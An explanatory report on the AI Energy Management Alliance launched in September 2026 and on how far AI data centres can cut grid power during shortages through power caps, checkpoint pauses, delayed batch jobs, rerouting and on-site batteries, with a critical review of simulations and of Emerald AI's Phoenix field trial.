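# How far AI data centers can cut their power use when the grid is short, and whether this reduces the grid capacity they need

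## The September 2026 launch and the two questions it raised

The largest AI data centers each draw as much electricity as a city, and in the United States the wait for a grid connection has become one of the main limits on building more of them. One proposed way to shorten that wait is power flexibility, a data center's ability to draw less power from the grid when asked. On 16 September 2026, Google, the chip maker Nvidia and Emerald AI, a startup that sells software for managing data centers' power use, launched the AI Energy Management Alliance (AEMA), a coalition to promote power flexibility.

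Eighteen launch partners joined the three founders. *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists them: the AI developer Anthropic, the chip company Analog Devices, the utility National Grid, the power companies AES, Constellation, NRG and RWE, and Calibrant Energy, Camus, ClearPath, Encoord, Fluence, Generate Capital, GridUnity, PassKey, Splight, Verrus and Voltus. Some sell things that a flexible data center would need. For example, Fluence supplies grid batteries, and Voltus pays electricity customers to cut their demand and sells the combined cuts to grid operators. No regional grid operator is on the list, although AEMA's plans depend heavily on the rules those operators set.

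The initials AEMA predate the coalition. According to pv magazine's *Demand response alliance launched* (2014), the Advanced Energy Management Alliance started in February 2014 as a trade association for companies in demand response, the business of getting customers to cut their use of grid power on request, usually for payment or better terms. Wood's *Wellinghoff to Advise New Demand Response Trade Association* names three such companies as its founders (EnerNOC, Comverge and Johnson Controls) and Comverge's Frank Lacey as its vice chairman. Lacey is now AEMA's executive director. The old group's 2020 member list, in Colbert's *PJM DRS on Capacity Market MOPR Order* (2020), includes both "Nest/Google" and NRG. By 2026 the association had become largely inactive, Emerald AI's chief executive Varun Sivaram told reporters, according to Harder's *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition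 for data centers* (2026). The relaunched association no longer promotes demand response in general and works only on AI data centers.

### The bargain

AEMA proposes giving data centers earlier or larger grid connections if they can reliably draw less power from the grid when electricity is scarce.

A planned data center of 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy in a year if it always ran at full power. If its operator agreed to cut that draw by a quarter, or 250 MW, for up to 40 hours a year (both figures are illustrative), it would give up at most 10,000 MWh. The curtailment rate, the share of the year's possible energy use that the operator gives up, would then be about 0.11%. The idea is appealing because this small loss of energy reduces the power the grid has to deliver during those hours from 1,000 MW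 to 750 MW.

Writing for Nvidia, Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, set out four principles:

- Before a facility connects, everyone should know its obligations: how it stays connected through brief grid disturbances, when it reduces its draw and how it responds to an emergency.
- Technical requirements, measures of performance and the sharing of operating data should follow common standards.
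- Customers who make credible and verifiable commitments to flexibility should have a faster route to a connection, adjusted for risk.
- The cost of connecting should reflect a facility's actual effects on the system, with credit for benefits such as upgrades that the utility no longer has to build.

The obligation to stay connected matters because a sudden loss of 1,000 MW of demand unbalances the system much as the failure of a large power plant does, so utilities want cuts they can predict and control. Parker gave no figures for these requirements. AEMA's members still have to negotiate with utilities and regulators how deep the cuts must be and how many hours they must last. According to Harder, Sivaram added that facilities should qualify only if their ability to cut demand is "verifiable and enforceable."

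The coalition also hopes to calm a public that has turned against data centers. On the day of the launch, the polling center AP-NORC and the University of Chicago published a July survey of 3,424 adults. According to Harder's summary, 84% said they were concerned about data centers' effect on local electricity prices, and 79% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans wanted developers to pay for the grid upgrades their projects require. The 84% probably includes many people who are only mildly worried, since AP-NORC's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (2026) describes most adults as "at least somewhat concerned" about prices, water and outages. A week after the launch, the Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reported that views had become more negative since January, with many people still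 unsure or unfamiliar with the subject.

AEMA's fourth principle is slightly at odds with the wish to make developers pay. If a flexible data center lets the utility avoid an upgrade, there is no upgrade cost to assign. But if the upgrade is still needed and the developer has already received the discount, other customers cover the difference.

### Who gains

Nvidia sells the chips that fill these data centers, which need power to use them. In its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), Nvidia told shareholders that the amount of intelligence a system can produce "is bounded by energy." Google builds and runs data centers and needs grid connections for new ones. Emerald AI has the most direct stake of the three, because its software is worth more wherever a utility rewards flexibility. In February 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of roughly $250 million, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

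The members also do business with one another. Nvidia invested in Emerald AI's first funding round, as did Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, in a personal capacity (Axios, *Nvidia stakes new startup that flips script on data center power*, 2025). Google signed a three-year, 100 MW contract with Voltus in PJM, the grid region that stretches from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois (Bonner, *Google signs 100MW distributed energy resource VPP agreement with Voltus for PJM*, 2026). Six months before the launch, Nvidia announced that it and Emerald AI were working with AES, Constellation and four other energy companies on data centers of this kind (NVIDIA, 2026).

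The presence of power producers in the coalition is more surprising, because in 2014 they were the opposition. Utilities and generators in Pennsylvania were then challenging the cost of demand-response programs before the state's regulator. Jon Wellinghoff, a former federal energy regulator who advised the old alliance, expected traditional suppliers to keep resisting. Demand response "will cut into their profits," he told Utility Dive. Ordinary demand response reduces a producer's existing sales in the hours when prices are highest, whereas a new data center adds sales. The 1,000 MW data center would add up to 8.75 million MWh a year, even after its operator has given up 10,000 MWh.

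A regulated utility such as National Grid has conflicting interests. Utilities typically earn a return on the money they invest in lines and substations, so they lose potential income when an upgrade is avoided. But a very large customer that connects years earlier also starts paying years earlier for wires the utility already owns. Some developers who can't get a connection are building their own power plants, which compete with both utilities and producers. Sivaram (2026), in *Data centers can be good citizens*, warned that this deprives utilities of high-paying customers whose revenue could fund upgrades and hold rates down for everyone else.

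Many of the people best placed to measure flexibility work for firms that profit if regulators count it, though this does not make the case for flexibility wrong.

### Why utilities build for the worst hours

Supply on a power grid has to match demand at every moment. So utilities need enough capacity (the most power that plants can generate or lines can carry) to meet the highest demand of the year, even if that peak lasts only a few hours. Much of the equipment is partly idle the rest of the year. Sivaram put average use of the American grid's capacity at 50%, and claimed that data centers with moderate flexibility could add 100 gigawatts of demand without exceeding existing capacity.

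Suppose the 1,000 MW data center joins a region where demand averages 11,000 MW and peaks at 20,000 MW on a hot August afternoon. The region's existing plants could easily serve it in most hours, but planners prepare for the August peak, which is now 21,000 MW, and add a reserve in case some plants break down. Their goal is resource adequacy, which means having enough generation and dependable demand cuts to meet demand except in very rare hours. If the data center drops to 750 MW whenever total demand would otherwise pass 20,750 MW, the peak grows by 750 MW instead of 1,000 MW, and the region needs fewer new plants.

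The argument that flexible data centers lower everyone's bills rests on the same arithmetic. Sivaram cited an estimate from the Brattle Group, a consultancy, that each 10 percent gain in the grid's utilization lowers rates by about 3.4 percent. Rates fall because the fixed cost of plants and wires is spread over more sales. This works only if the new customer doesn't force the utility to buy a comparable amount of new plants and wires, which is the point in dispute.

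Grid capacity includes both generating capacity and network capacity. Generating capacity serves a whole region, since a plant at one end can usually supply a customer at the other. Network capacity is specific to each line, substation and transformer, and any one of them can be full while power is abundant elsewhere.

A connection study focuses mainly on the network. It is the central engineering analysis in interconnection, the process of studying, approving and building a customer's link to the grid. Engineers add the new customer to a model of the network and check whether any equipment would overload or any voltage would fall too low, including after a major component fails. The result determines which upgrades the project needs, and therefore much of its cost and waiting time. Suppose the substation nearest the data center can deliver 1,000 MW with all its transformers working but 750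 MW with the largest one out of service. The substation would have enough capacity on almost every day of the decade, but the engineers have to plan for an outage of the largest transformer, so they require an additional one, which delays the data center's connection.

*Power Access for AI*, by the think tank CSIS, criticizes engineers for assuming a worst-case draw in these studies and so requiring new lines, substations and transformers for a total peak that rarely occurs. They treat on-site equipment the same way. A 250 MW battery beside a 1,000 MW data center could reduce its draw from the grid, but engineers who assume everything pulls power at once count the battery as another load, for a total of 1,250 MW.

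With a firm connection, the utility promises full power at all times except in an emergency. With a flexible connection, the customer accepts agreed cuts. The operator in the example could take 1,000 MW on ordinary days and drop to 750 MW within minutes if the big transformer failed, and it would not have to wait for the new one. Sometimes the flexible terms last only until the utility finishes the upgrade. The data center then gets its power early, but the utility still builds the same equipment. Parker says the benefit is to "avoid or defer costly infrastructure upgrades," but avoiding an upgrade and deferring it are worth very different amounts to other customers.

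The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works closely with utilities, is developing a common vocabulary for specifying such contracts. Construction Dive listed its main terms as how much notice a data center needs, how long and how often it can respond, and how large and how fast the cut is. An operator might offer to cut 250 MW at half an hour's notice, for up to four hours, ten times a year. That adds up to the 40 hours of the earlier example, but it would not help with the failed transformer, which calls for a response within minutes and possibly for days. The rules for these contracts were still unsettled at the launch, though in June 2026 federal regulators had directed regional grid operators to examine new options for connecting large flexible customers.

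### What the chips are doing

How easily an operator can find those 250 MW depends on the work in progress.

Training is the long computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of chips often work together on one model. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data and exchanges results with the others, and the next step starts only when the slowest chip has finished. A run can take weeks or months. Training seems well suited to pausing because no customer is waiting for an immediate response, and operators regularly save checkpoints, copies of the run's state from which it can resume. But a pause leaves very expensive chips idle, and a developer racing to release a model may care far more about a lost day than about the price of electricity.

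Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. In interactive inference, a person or another program is waiting for the reply, as when someone types to a chatbot or a programmer waits for a coding assistant to finish a task. The operator can't hold these requests until the evening, but it can send them to another data center if chips are free there. It can also use power capping, which limits the power each chip may draw and slows the work without stopping it, though customers may not accept slower answers.

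Batch inference uses the same models, but no user is waiting for an immediate response. A company might submit a million documents for sorting and ask for the results by morning, so a four-hour delay does no harm if the deadline is still met. This makes batch inference the easiest work to postpone, but an operator may not have enough of it. If batch jobs use 100 of the data center's 1,000 MW, stopping all of them saves 100 MW, and the other 150 MW of the reduction must come from elsewhere. The postponed jobs will also need chips later, on top of those needed for the work already scheduled then.

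### Cutting grid draw without slowing a job

The other 150 MW could come entirely from on-site resources, which are batteries and generators that let the data center draw less from the grid while computing continues. Compute flexibility is the part of power flexibility that comes from slowing, pausing, delaying or moving computing work. A battery that supplies 250 MW for four hours stores 1,000 MWh, and every chip can run at full speed during that time. The battery then has to recharge, which adds to the site's demand. A generator can run longer, if its fuel and air-quality permit allow.

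AEMA does not distinguish between the two. It asks how fast and for how long a facility can cut its grid draw and leaves the method to the operator, so a member could meet its terms in full without slowing any computing jobs. EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* takes the same technology-neutral approach. Emerald AI's product combines the methods, with Fortune (2026) describing a platform that coordinates on-site energy resources "alongside computational flexibility."

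This neutrality makes sense for a utility, because a drop in demand at the meter has the same effect on the grid whatever caused it, but it makes it harder to learn how flexible AI computing is. For example, Google had committed 1 gigawatt of reducible demand to utilities by the launch. That figure refers to power drawn from the grid, and it isn't enough on its own to work out how much computing Google would slow.

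The distinction also matters because doubts about data centers and demand response have mostly been commercial. David Mytton, a veteran of the data center industry, dismissed the subject as academic research "completely disconnected from commercial realities." Sharma Frank, an adviser to Emerald AI who quotes him, thought this fairly described the status quo at the time and decided to work on changing it. A battery avoids much of Mytton's objection because no customer's work slows down, but it costs money and can supply power only until its charge runs out.

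### The two questions

The launch left open how far operators can slow, pause or move training and inference without harming customers or training runs. It also left open whether this flexibility reduces the generating and network capacity that new data centers need.

Suppose the answer to the first question is yes, and the operator of the 1,000 MW data center can shed 250 MW of computing whenever it likes. How much grid capacity this saves still depends on the grid. If the jobs can wait four hours but a cold spell keeps supplies short for two days, the region still needs the power plants. If the operator moves the jobs to a second site in the same region, it relieves the local transformer but leaves the region's total demand unchanged. Delaying the jobs until midnight helps the region through its afternoon peak but doesn't help with a transformer that fails at one in the morning. And if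 the contract lets the operator refuse to cut power in a busy week, a careful planner will count the cut as zero.

The number of data centers also matters. With one such data center, the example region passes its old peak of 20,000 MW only when other demand exceeds 19,000 MW, which may well happen for no more than a few dozen hours a year. With five, the threshold falls to 15,000 MW. Other demand would exceed that on many ordinary summer days, so 40 hours of cuts a year would no longer be enough.

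## Engineering analysis: how training and inference can use less power

An operator can lower a data center's computing load by slowing the chips, pausing running jobs, delaying jobs that have not started, or sending work to another site. These methods meet different needs on the grid. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (October 2026) distinguishes energy use that can wait, power that can change within seconds or minutes, and service that can stop entirely. By September 2026, engineers had measured most of the effects of these methods on computing work, but usually on a few dozen or a few hundred chips, while a 1,000 MW data center would hold hundreds of thousands.

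### Slowing the chips

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). Each GPU model has a maximum power, which is 700 watts (W) for Nvidia's H200. An operator can set a lower limit, called a power cap, and the chip then reduces its clock frequency, the rate at which its circuits step through calculations, until it draws no more than the cap allows. An operator can also lower the frequency directly. Either change takes effect within seconds without stopping the job. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a London trial in which software that could cap chips and pause jobs cut the power draw of a 130-kilowatt (kW) cluster by about 30% in 40 seconds. A cap can stay on for as long as the grid needs it, but more work is lost the longer it lasts.

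Under a moderate power cap, a chip's power use falls faster than its speed. The power it uses to switch its circuits is proportional to the clock frequency times the square of the voltage, and a slower clock lets the chip run at a lower voltage. If frequency and voltage both drop by 10%, switching power falls by about 27% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.73), while calculations slow by only 10%. The saving for the whole chip is smaller because part of its power use doesn't depend on clock frequency. The chip also needs a minimum voltage, and once it reaches that level, slowing the clock further saves much less power for each bit of speed lost.

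A GPU also spends part of its time waiting for data from memory, which a power cap does not slow. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested Nvidia's H100 and H200 at caps from 200 to 700 W and found the same memory frequency at every setting. A job that mostly waits for memory therefore loses little speed when a cap slows its calculations.

The best measurements of this effect in training come from Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, published in the month of the launch. They ran 25 training jobs on up to 32 H200s, repeating each at several caps for 131 runs in all. For each cap they divided the fractional loss of power by the fractional loss of speed:

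(1 − P/Pmax) ÷ (1 − T/Tmax)

Here P is the GPUs' power and T is the job's throughput under the cap, and Pmax and Tmax are their values without a cap. The average over all caps is the job's Power Flexibility Index. An index of 1 means that power and throughput fall by the same proportion, and a higher index means that throughput falls proportionally less than power.

Every job scored above 1, from 1.10 to 2.67. The median was 1.27 for dense models, which use all of their parameters for every word they process. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time and depend more on memory, scored higher. Their median was 1.43 in pre-training, which builds a model from scratch, and 2.10 in fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing one. A cap that cuts the chips' power by 19% reduces their speed by about 15% at an index of 1.27 and by about 9% at 2.10.

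Suppose a power cap slows a training run by 15% for three hours. The run loses 15% of 180 minutes, so it finishes 27 minutes late. For a 30-day run, that is a delay of about 0.06%.

That work comes entirely from Emerald AI staff, and the company's product depends on the result, but the physics and the independent memory measurements support it. The bigger problem is that its measurements cover only the GPUs, while processors, network equipment and fans may keep drawing nearly as much power as before. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, used scheduling records to reconstruct six months of power use in a fleet of 155,410 GPUs at the Chinese company Alibaba, and estimated that the GPUs running jobs drew about 67% of the computing equipment's power. If the 1,000 MW data center had the same proportions and its cooling load fell in step, a cut of 250 MW through capping alone would require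 about 37% less GPU power. At an index of 1.27, the site would lose roughly 29% of its speed, or just under 12 hours of computing over the 40 hours of cuts in a year. That probably understates the loss slightly, because the index averages over shallow and deep caps, and deep caps lose more speed for each watt saved. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports that pre-training jobs in the Phoenix trial were especially sensitive to deep caps.

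### Why one slow group delays a whole run

Capping power to only some of the chips in a training run is usually a mistake. If an operator caps 1,000 of a run's 10,000 GPUs enough to slow them by 15%, the other 9,000 finish their share of each step on time and then wait for the capped GPUs' results, so the whole run slows by nearly 15%.

Engineers know this problem well from faulty hardware. *Guard* (2026) notes that even one GPU running below its normal frequency can slow the exchange of results for every participating device. *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025) lists overheating and power-supply trouble among the causes of such slowdowns. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) found that slow machines and uneven work wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours in the production training jobs it examined. In jobs that ran at less than a third of their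 proper speed, fewer than 3% of workers caused the slowdown. A badly distributed power cap would slow training in the same way.

An operator should therefore cap all the chips within a run equally but cut some runs more than others. Colangelo and colleagues simulated this for groups of 100 jobs that had to reduce their power by 30%. Spreading the cut evenly lost some throughput compared with a perfect allocation, and making deeper cuts to the jobs less sensitive to lost power recovered 63% of that loss. The gain depends on having many separate jobs, so a site that devotes all its chips to one large model would not get it.

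### Pausing at a checkpoint

A pause cuts power much more than a cap does, but idle chips still draw some power, which Li assumed to be 20% of their rated maximum. Low-priority jobs in the Alibaba fleet accounted for 5.99 MW on average. Stopping all of them would have immediately saved only 3.55 MW, because their idle chips would still have drawn 2.44 MW.

On Colangelo and colleagues' scale, a pause would score about 0.8 at best, because it saves at most about 80% of the power and loses 100% of the speed. Even the most sensitive job in their tests scored higher under a power cap. Pausing makes sense when the grid needs a deeper cut than capping can provide, or when some jobs matter much less than others.

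When a training run pauses, it loses the time of the pause itself, any work done since the last checkpoint, and the time needed to restart. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, gives detailed figures for the last two from a training run on 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. In its main phase, the run saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours, and each save took around 18 seconds (up to 32 seconds in later phases). When the run stopped unexpectedly, it lost 0.98 hours of work on average, and reloading the model and its data took another 33 minutes.

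With a minute's notice, the operator of such a run could save a new checkpoint before a three-hour pause and lose a little over three and a half hours in total, compared with about four and a half hours without notice. The amount of repeated work grows quickly with the size of the run. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that a run on 16,000 GPUs with checkpoints every 30 minutes repeats an average of 4,096 GPU-hours of work each time it fails.

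Restart times vary widely. *PHOENIX* (2026) measured 150 seconds for a small model on 64 machines. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found that a restart took up to 10 minutes on about 98,000 GPUs, even after much work to shorten it. Reconnecting the GPUs to one another took about 200 seconds of that, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs. The first training step then took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which reconnecting took even longer on a much smaller cluster, at 1,000 seconds for 2,048 GPUs.

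All of these figures come from recovery after failures. Restarting after a planned pause should be somewhat faster, because no one has to find a replacement for a broken chip. Still, it makes little sense to pause a run for 15 minutes if restarting it takes half an hour. Restart time matters less when pauses are long and rare. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* treats it as negligible, because training jobs often run for days or weeks. At Lablup's 33 minutes per restart, ten pauses a year would add only five and a half hours.

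Salpekar and colleagues also made it possible to stop part of a training run by dividing it into replicas, copies of the model that each occupy thousands of GPUs and train on different data. When a chip fails, only its replica goes offline, which cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3. An operator could perhaps use the same design to turn off a replica or two when the grid is short of power and keep training on the rest. Meta did not test it for that purpose, and the evidence that missing replicas don't harm the finished model comes from an experiment on 256 GPUs.

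### Delaying batch jobs

A scheduler can immediately stop starting new batch jobs, but the site's power falls only as running jobs finish. If most of them last six hours, this does little for an emergency that began ten minutes ago. It works better for a peak that the grid operator forecast the day before. The scheduler can then delay new jobs for as long as their deadlines allow.

*Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* (Su, Du and Wang, 2026) simulated this method; it came out later in September and cites AEMA's launch. It used one day of 2020 records from an Alibaba cluster, with 7,828 jobs and a total demand of about 540 kW. The model could move the start of a batch job but not interrupt it once it was running. How far a job could move depended on how long it had originally waited in the queue, plus an allowance proportional to its running time.

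The aim was to reduce demand from 3:00 to 3:25 p.m. With no extra delay allowance, the modeled reduction was 10.76 kW, about 2% of demand. When each job could be delayed by a further 100% of its running time, the reduction was 32.47 kW. Su and colleagues report this as about 7% of demand, but it works out to 6%. For this 25-minute event, the model shifted the affected jobs by an average of 90 minutes in the first case and almost two and a half hours in the second.

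Longer cuts had to be shallower. With an extra allowance of 40% of running time, a cut of 10 kW could last 340 minutes in the model, a cut of 15 kW 195 minutes, and a cut of 20 kW 120 minutes. The deeper cuts also postponed less energy in total, about 40 kWh for the 20 kW cut compared with 57 kWh for the 10 kW cut.

The weak point of this method is that it uses past waiting times to decide which jobs can wait. An urgent job may have waited because the cluster was full, and a job that could have waited until morning may have started at once. Li had the same problem with Alibaba's 2026 fleet and got a much lower estimate. High-priority training and batch inference that could in principle move to another time used 9.61 MW on average, but newly arriving jobs that had waited an hour or more used only 0.008 MW, because the scheduler was already starting nearly all jobs promptly. Li notes that a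 different policy might uncover more flexibility, which seems right because neither dataset records what delays customers would have accepted.

### Sending work to another site

Williams and colleagues tested rerouting interactive requests by running the same language model on two 60 kW clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago, each with 80 H100 GPUs. During a winter demand peak in Virginia, they lowered the power limit on every Ashburn GPU to 375 W over 15 minutes and held it there for three hours. Software that routes each request by response time sent about 10% of Ashburn's traffic to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW.

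In Ashburn, the average wait for the first piece of an answer rose by about 30 milliseconds, which users would hardly have noticed. In Chicago, the wait jumped briefly, until the system brought more GPUs into service. A benchmarking tool generated the requests, so the test involved no real customers, although the paper calls this "live inference traffic."

The second site needs free chips with the right model already loaded, and if every site is busy at the same time of day, none can take the extra traffic. Because Ashburn and Chicago are both in PJM, the shift reduced the load on the network in Virginia but not on PJM as a whole.

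Moving a training run is harder because the operator needs a second cluster of idle GPUs. Lablup's run would need 480, and companies rarely leave hundreds of such chips idle. Copying the files is a smaller obstacle. Each checkpoint in that run held about 1.3 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits per second could copy in under two minutes. Splitting the run between distant sites is also difficult, because its chips exchange results constantly. In Meta's network, a message between two data center buildings takes 30 times as long as one between GPUs in the same rack, even though the buildings are near each other.

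### Why live requests leave less room

Suppose an inference service can answer 100 requests a second and receives 90. A power cap that slows it by 15% leaves it able to answer 85, so the queue grows by five requests every second. After ten minutes, 3,000 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 35 seconds. The same cap would delay a training run by 90 seconds over those ten minutes, which nobody would notice. At a quiet hour, with 60 requests arriving each second, the service could run under the same cap without a queue, and each answer would take only slightly longer. How far an inference service can cut its power without causing a queue therefore depends on how busy it is when the grid is short, and the operator doesn't choose when that happens.

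The effect of a power cap on inference depends on the workload. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the speed of this stage, called decoding, depends mostly on memory. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) found that a chip rated at 700 W drew only 150 to 282 W when it decoded a single answer, so caps above that level had no effect. The chip drew far more when it worked on a large batch of long answers, and a 280 W cap then cut some models' throughput by up to 44%.

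*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), another September paper, found a similar sharp drop in performance on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips when the power cap was set too low. A 400 W cap did not slow a single reasoning task. At 300 W, speed fell by a factor of 3.1 and the system used 2.5 times as much energy per token as at 400 W. With four requests arriving every second, however, the 300 W cap used slightly less energy per token than the 400 W one. The same cap can therefore work well for one kind of inference and badly for another on the same chip.

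Batch inference gives data centers more room to cut power because its users have agreed to wait. Background agents, programs that use a model to work through a long task such as repairing software, could add more. An agent that makes 200 calls to a model in sequence, at 15 seconds each, needs 50 minutes. If every call takes 10% longer, the task takes five minutes more. Someone who left it running over lunch may not care, but a programmer watching the screen will. The data center's operator can't tell these cases apart unless the customer indicates which applies, for instance by choosing a cheaper and slower class of service.

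### A simulated contest between training and inference

*Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) models training and inference together, adding a 300 MW training site and two 50 MW inference sites to a small standard test grid. The grid operator first works out which power schedules the grid can carry. The data center operator then keeps its work within those limits by slowing chips or rerouting requests, and tells the grid operator when checkpoints may cause sudden drops in demand.

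Over one simulated day, the sites used 2.6% less energy than their full demand, with most of the reduction in hours when the wind was weak. Training supplied 84.1% of the reduction. Its largest cut was 65.24 MW, compared with 5.59 MW for inference. Liu and colleagues conclude that training is far more flexible than inference.

The paper's numbers support a weaker conclusion. The training site was three times the size of the two inference sites together and would have used about 90% of the energy without any cuts, so its 84.1% share of the energy savings is slightly less than proportional. Inference cut a larger fraction of its own energy use (4.0% against 2.5%). Training's largest power cut was deeper, at 65.24 MW, or 22% of its normal draw, while inference's was 5.59 MW, or about 16% of its average draw. Much of that difference comes from the assumptions. The model could slow pre-training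 by up to half, but delay-tolerant inference by no more than 10% and real-time inference not at all. It also applied a penalty for every rerouted request.

Liu and colleagues' treatment of checkpoints also looks doubtful. A training site's power drops while it saves a checkpoint because the chips stop and wait, and in the simulation each drop averaged 58.59 MW. Liu and colleagues assume that a save lasts 15 to 30 minutes, but Lablup measured 18 to 32 seconds. Short drops are a different problem for the grid because they require a response within seconds and end before a planner working in 15-minute steps would see them. In November, *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) simulated filling such drops with inference jobs that can wait, which would steady the load on the grid without lowering its peak.

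On the small test grid, customers lost power in all 100 simulated cases without coordination and in none with it. On a model of New York's grid, which had 42 gigawatts of generation for a peak demand of 32 gigawatts, no customers lost power with or without coordination.

Neither September simulation ran real jobs, and both leave out factors that would matter in a live service. Su and colleagues' model knew the whole day's jobs in advance, which no scheduler does. Real users who get a slow answer may resend the request and add to the load, or switch to a competitor. Restarts also fail. In Lablup's records, only 4 of 12 series of automatic restarts resumed the run, though these followed faults, and restarts after a planned stop should succeed more often. Li accounts for this uncertainty by multiplying every estimate by the share of the theoretically available cut that a control system would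 actually deliver. That share is unknown, and only tests on working clusters can measure it.

### When the work comes back

A training run that loses 27 minutes to a power cap makes up the time by running longer at the end, perhaps weeks later, so the site's power draw doesn't rise above its normal level when the event is over. But postponed batch jobs run within hours, on top of the site's other work.

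They may bring extra work with them. Li gives the net energy saved, as a share of the energy cut during an event, as

1 − r × (1 + c/2h)

where r is the share of the postponed work that returns, c is the time between checkpoints and h is the length of the event, both in hours. If everything returns after a four-hour event and jobs save a checkpoint every hour, the result is −0.125. The data center ends up using more energy than if it had never cut, because each interrupted job repeats half an hour of work on average.

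For the Alibaba fleet, Li estimated that a dependable cut of 2.32 MW for four hours would leave a backlog that needed 10.44 MWh to run later. If the site could spend a tenth as much power on the backlog as on its other jobs, it would catch up in about four and a half hours. In winter, demand on many grids peaks in the evening and again the next morning. After a cut from 5 to 9 p.m., the site would catch up by about 1:30 a.m. With half as much power for the backlog, it would still be catching up at 6 a.m., as the morning peak began.

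## Field trials on working AI clusters

By September 2026, nearly all the published field evidence on compute flexibility came from trials of Emerald AI's software. On the day AEMA launched, Sivaram wrote that Emerald AI and Nvidia had completed "six global demonstrations" of flexible data centers. Emerald AI had listed five in a June presentation, each using at most 256 GPUs. The chips were in commercial data centers, but in every trial with detailed results the experimenters supplied the jobs. The trials are therefore better evidence that software can control a cluster's power than that customers would accept the effects on their jobs.

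### The Phoenix trial

Emerald AI ran the first trial in May 2025 on 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona, as part of EPRI's DCFlex program. The chips would draw about 100 kW at their full power of 400 W each. The fullest account is *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, and the journal *Nature Energy* later published the results.

The cluster had 32 nodes, each a server with eight GPUs. Emerald AI and Databricks, whose software managed the jobs, put together four mixes of work. Training and fine-tuning used about 80% of the nodes in one mix, about 90% in another, and roughly half in the other two, with inference using the rest. The training jobs built language models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The fine-tuning and inference jobs used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. No job used more than eight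 nodes, or 64 GPUs.

Every job had a label for the loss of average throughput it could tolerate over three to six hours:

- Flex 0: no loss
- Flex 1: up to 10%
- Flex 2: up to 25%
- Flex 3: up to 50%

Emerald AI chose the labels after consulting its industry partners. All the pre-training jobs were Flex 3, and the fine-tuning jobs were Flex 2 or Flex 3. The inference jobs were Flex 0 in three of the mixes, so the software could not adjust them. In the fourth, which was one of the evenly split mixes, the three inference jobs were Flex 1, 2 and 3.

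Two local utilities, Salt River Project and Arizona Public Service, set the technical requirements. The software had to lower the cluster's power over 15 minutes to 25% below its average, hold it there for three hours during the utility's peak, and let it rise again over 15 minutes without going above its earlier level. Amperon, a forecasting company, supplied the grid data that showed when the peak would come. These peak events came with 24 hours' notice, according to Latitude Media's *Nvidia and Oracle tapped this startup to flex a Phoenix data center*.

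The software met the requirements on both days, May 1 for Arizona Public Service and May 3 for Salt River Project. It also cut power by 15% and then by a further 10% in a re-enactment of a California emergency from August 2020. Altogether, Emerald AI ran 33 experiments of three to six hours with 212 jobs. It reported that the software made the required power cut in every experiment and that no job exceeded its label's limit. The company's June 2026 presentation gives the Phoenix cut as 40%, but the published account supports only 25%.

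The 25% cut was in the GPUs' power, which Emerald AI measured with Nvidia's chip-monitoring tool. If the GPUs drew about two-thirds of the computing equipment's power, as Li estimated for the Alibaba fleet, and the rest of the equipment drew the same amount as before, the equipment's total power would have fallen by about 17%.

### How the software chose which jobs to slow

Emerald AI's control program, Emerald Conductor, could cap the chips' power, pause a job after saving a checkpoint, or take away some of a job's GPUs and let it continue on the rest. Before the events, Emerald AI profiled every job to learn how its speed changed with the power it used. It put those profiles into a simulator that could predict the cluster's total power and each job's throughput under different combinations of these controls.

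For each event, the software looked for a combination that delivered the required cut without pushing any job past its limit. Emerald AI tried two ways of dividing the slowdown among jobs. The "greedy" method starts with the most flexible jobs and affects as few jobs as possible. The "fair" method spreads the slowdown across the flexible jobs in proportion to their labels, so a Flex 3 job slows twice as much as a Flex 2 job.

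If every node in the mix with 80% training draws the same power and slows in proportion to its power cut, a 25% cut means saving the power of eight of the 32 nodes. Six nodes run Flex 0 inference, so the other 26 have to supply the whole cut. Under the fair method, the 20 nodes with Flex 3 jobs would run about 35% slower and the six with a Flex 2 job about 17% slower. A greedy method that only pauses jobs might stop the eight-node training job. With idle chips at Li's assumed 20% of full power, this would save only 6.4 nodes' worth, so the software would have to stop a second job.

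Conductor then sent commands to a program on each node, which set the new power limit or saved a checkpoint and stopped the job. The simulator's predictions of cluster power were typically off by about 4.5%.

The software used different controls in the two utility events. On May 1 it paused some jobs and took GPUs from others, without capping power. On May 3 it combined power caps with pauses. Across all the experiments, fair capping gave the best average throughput because the software could adjust caps in small steps, while greedy pausing disturbed the fewest jobs. Emerald AI thought the fair combination of caps and pauses was the best compromise between throughput and the number of jobs disturbed.

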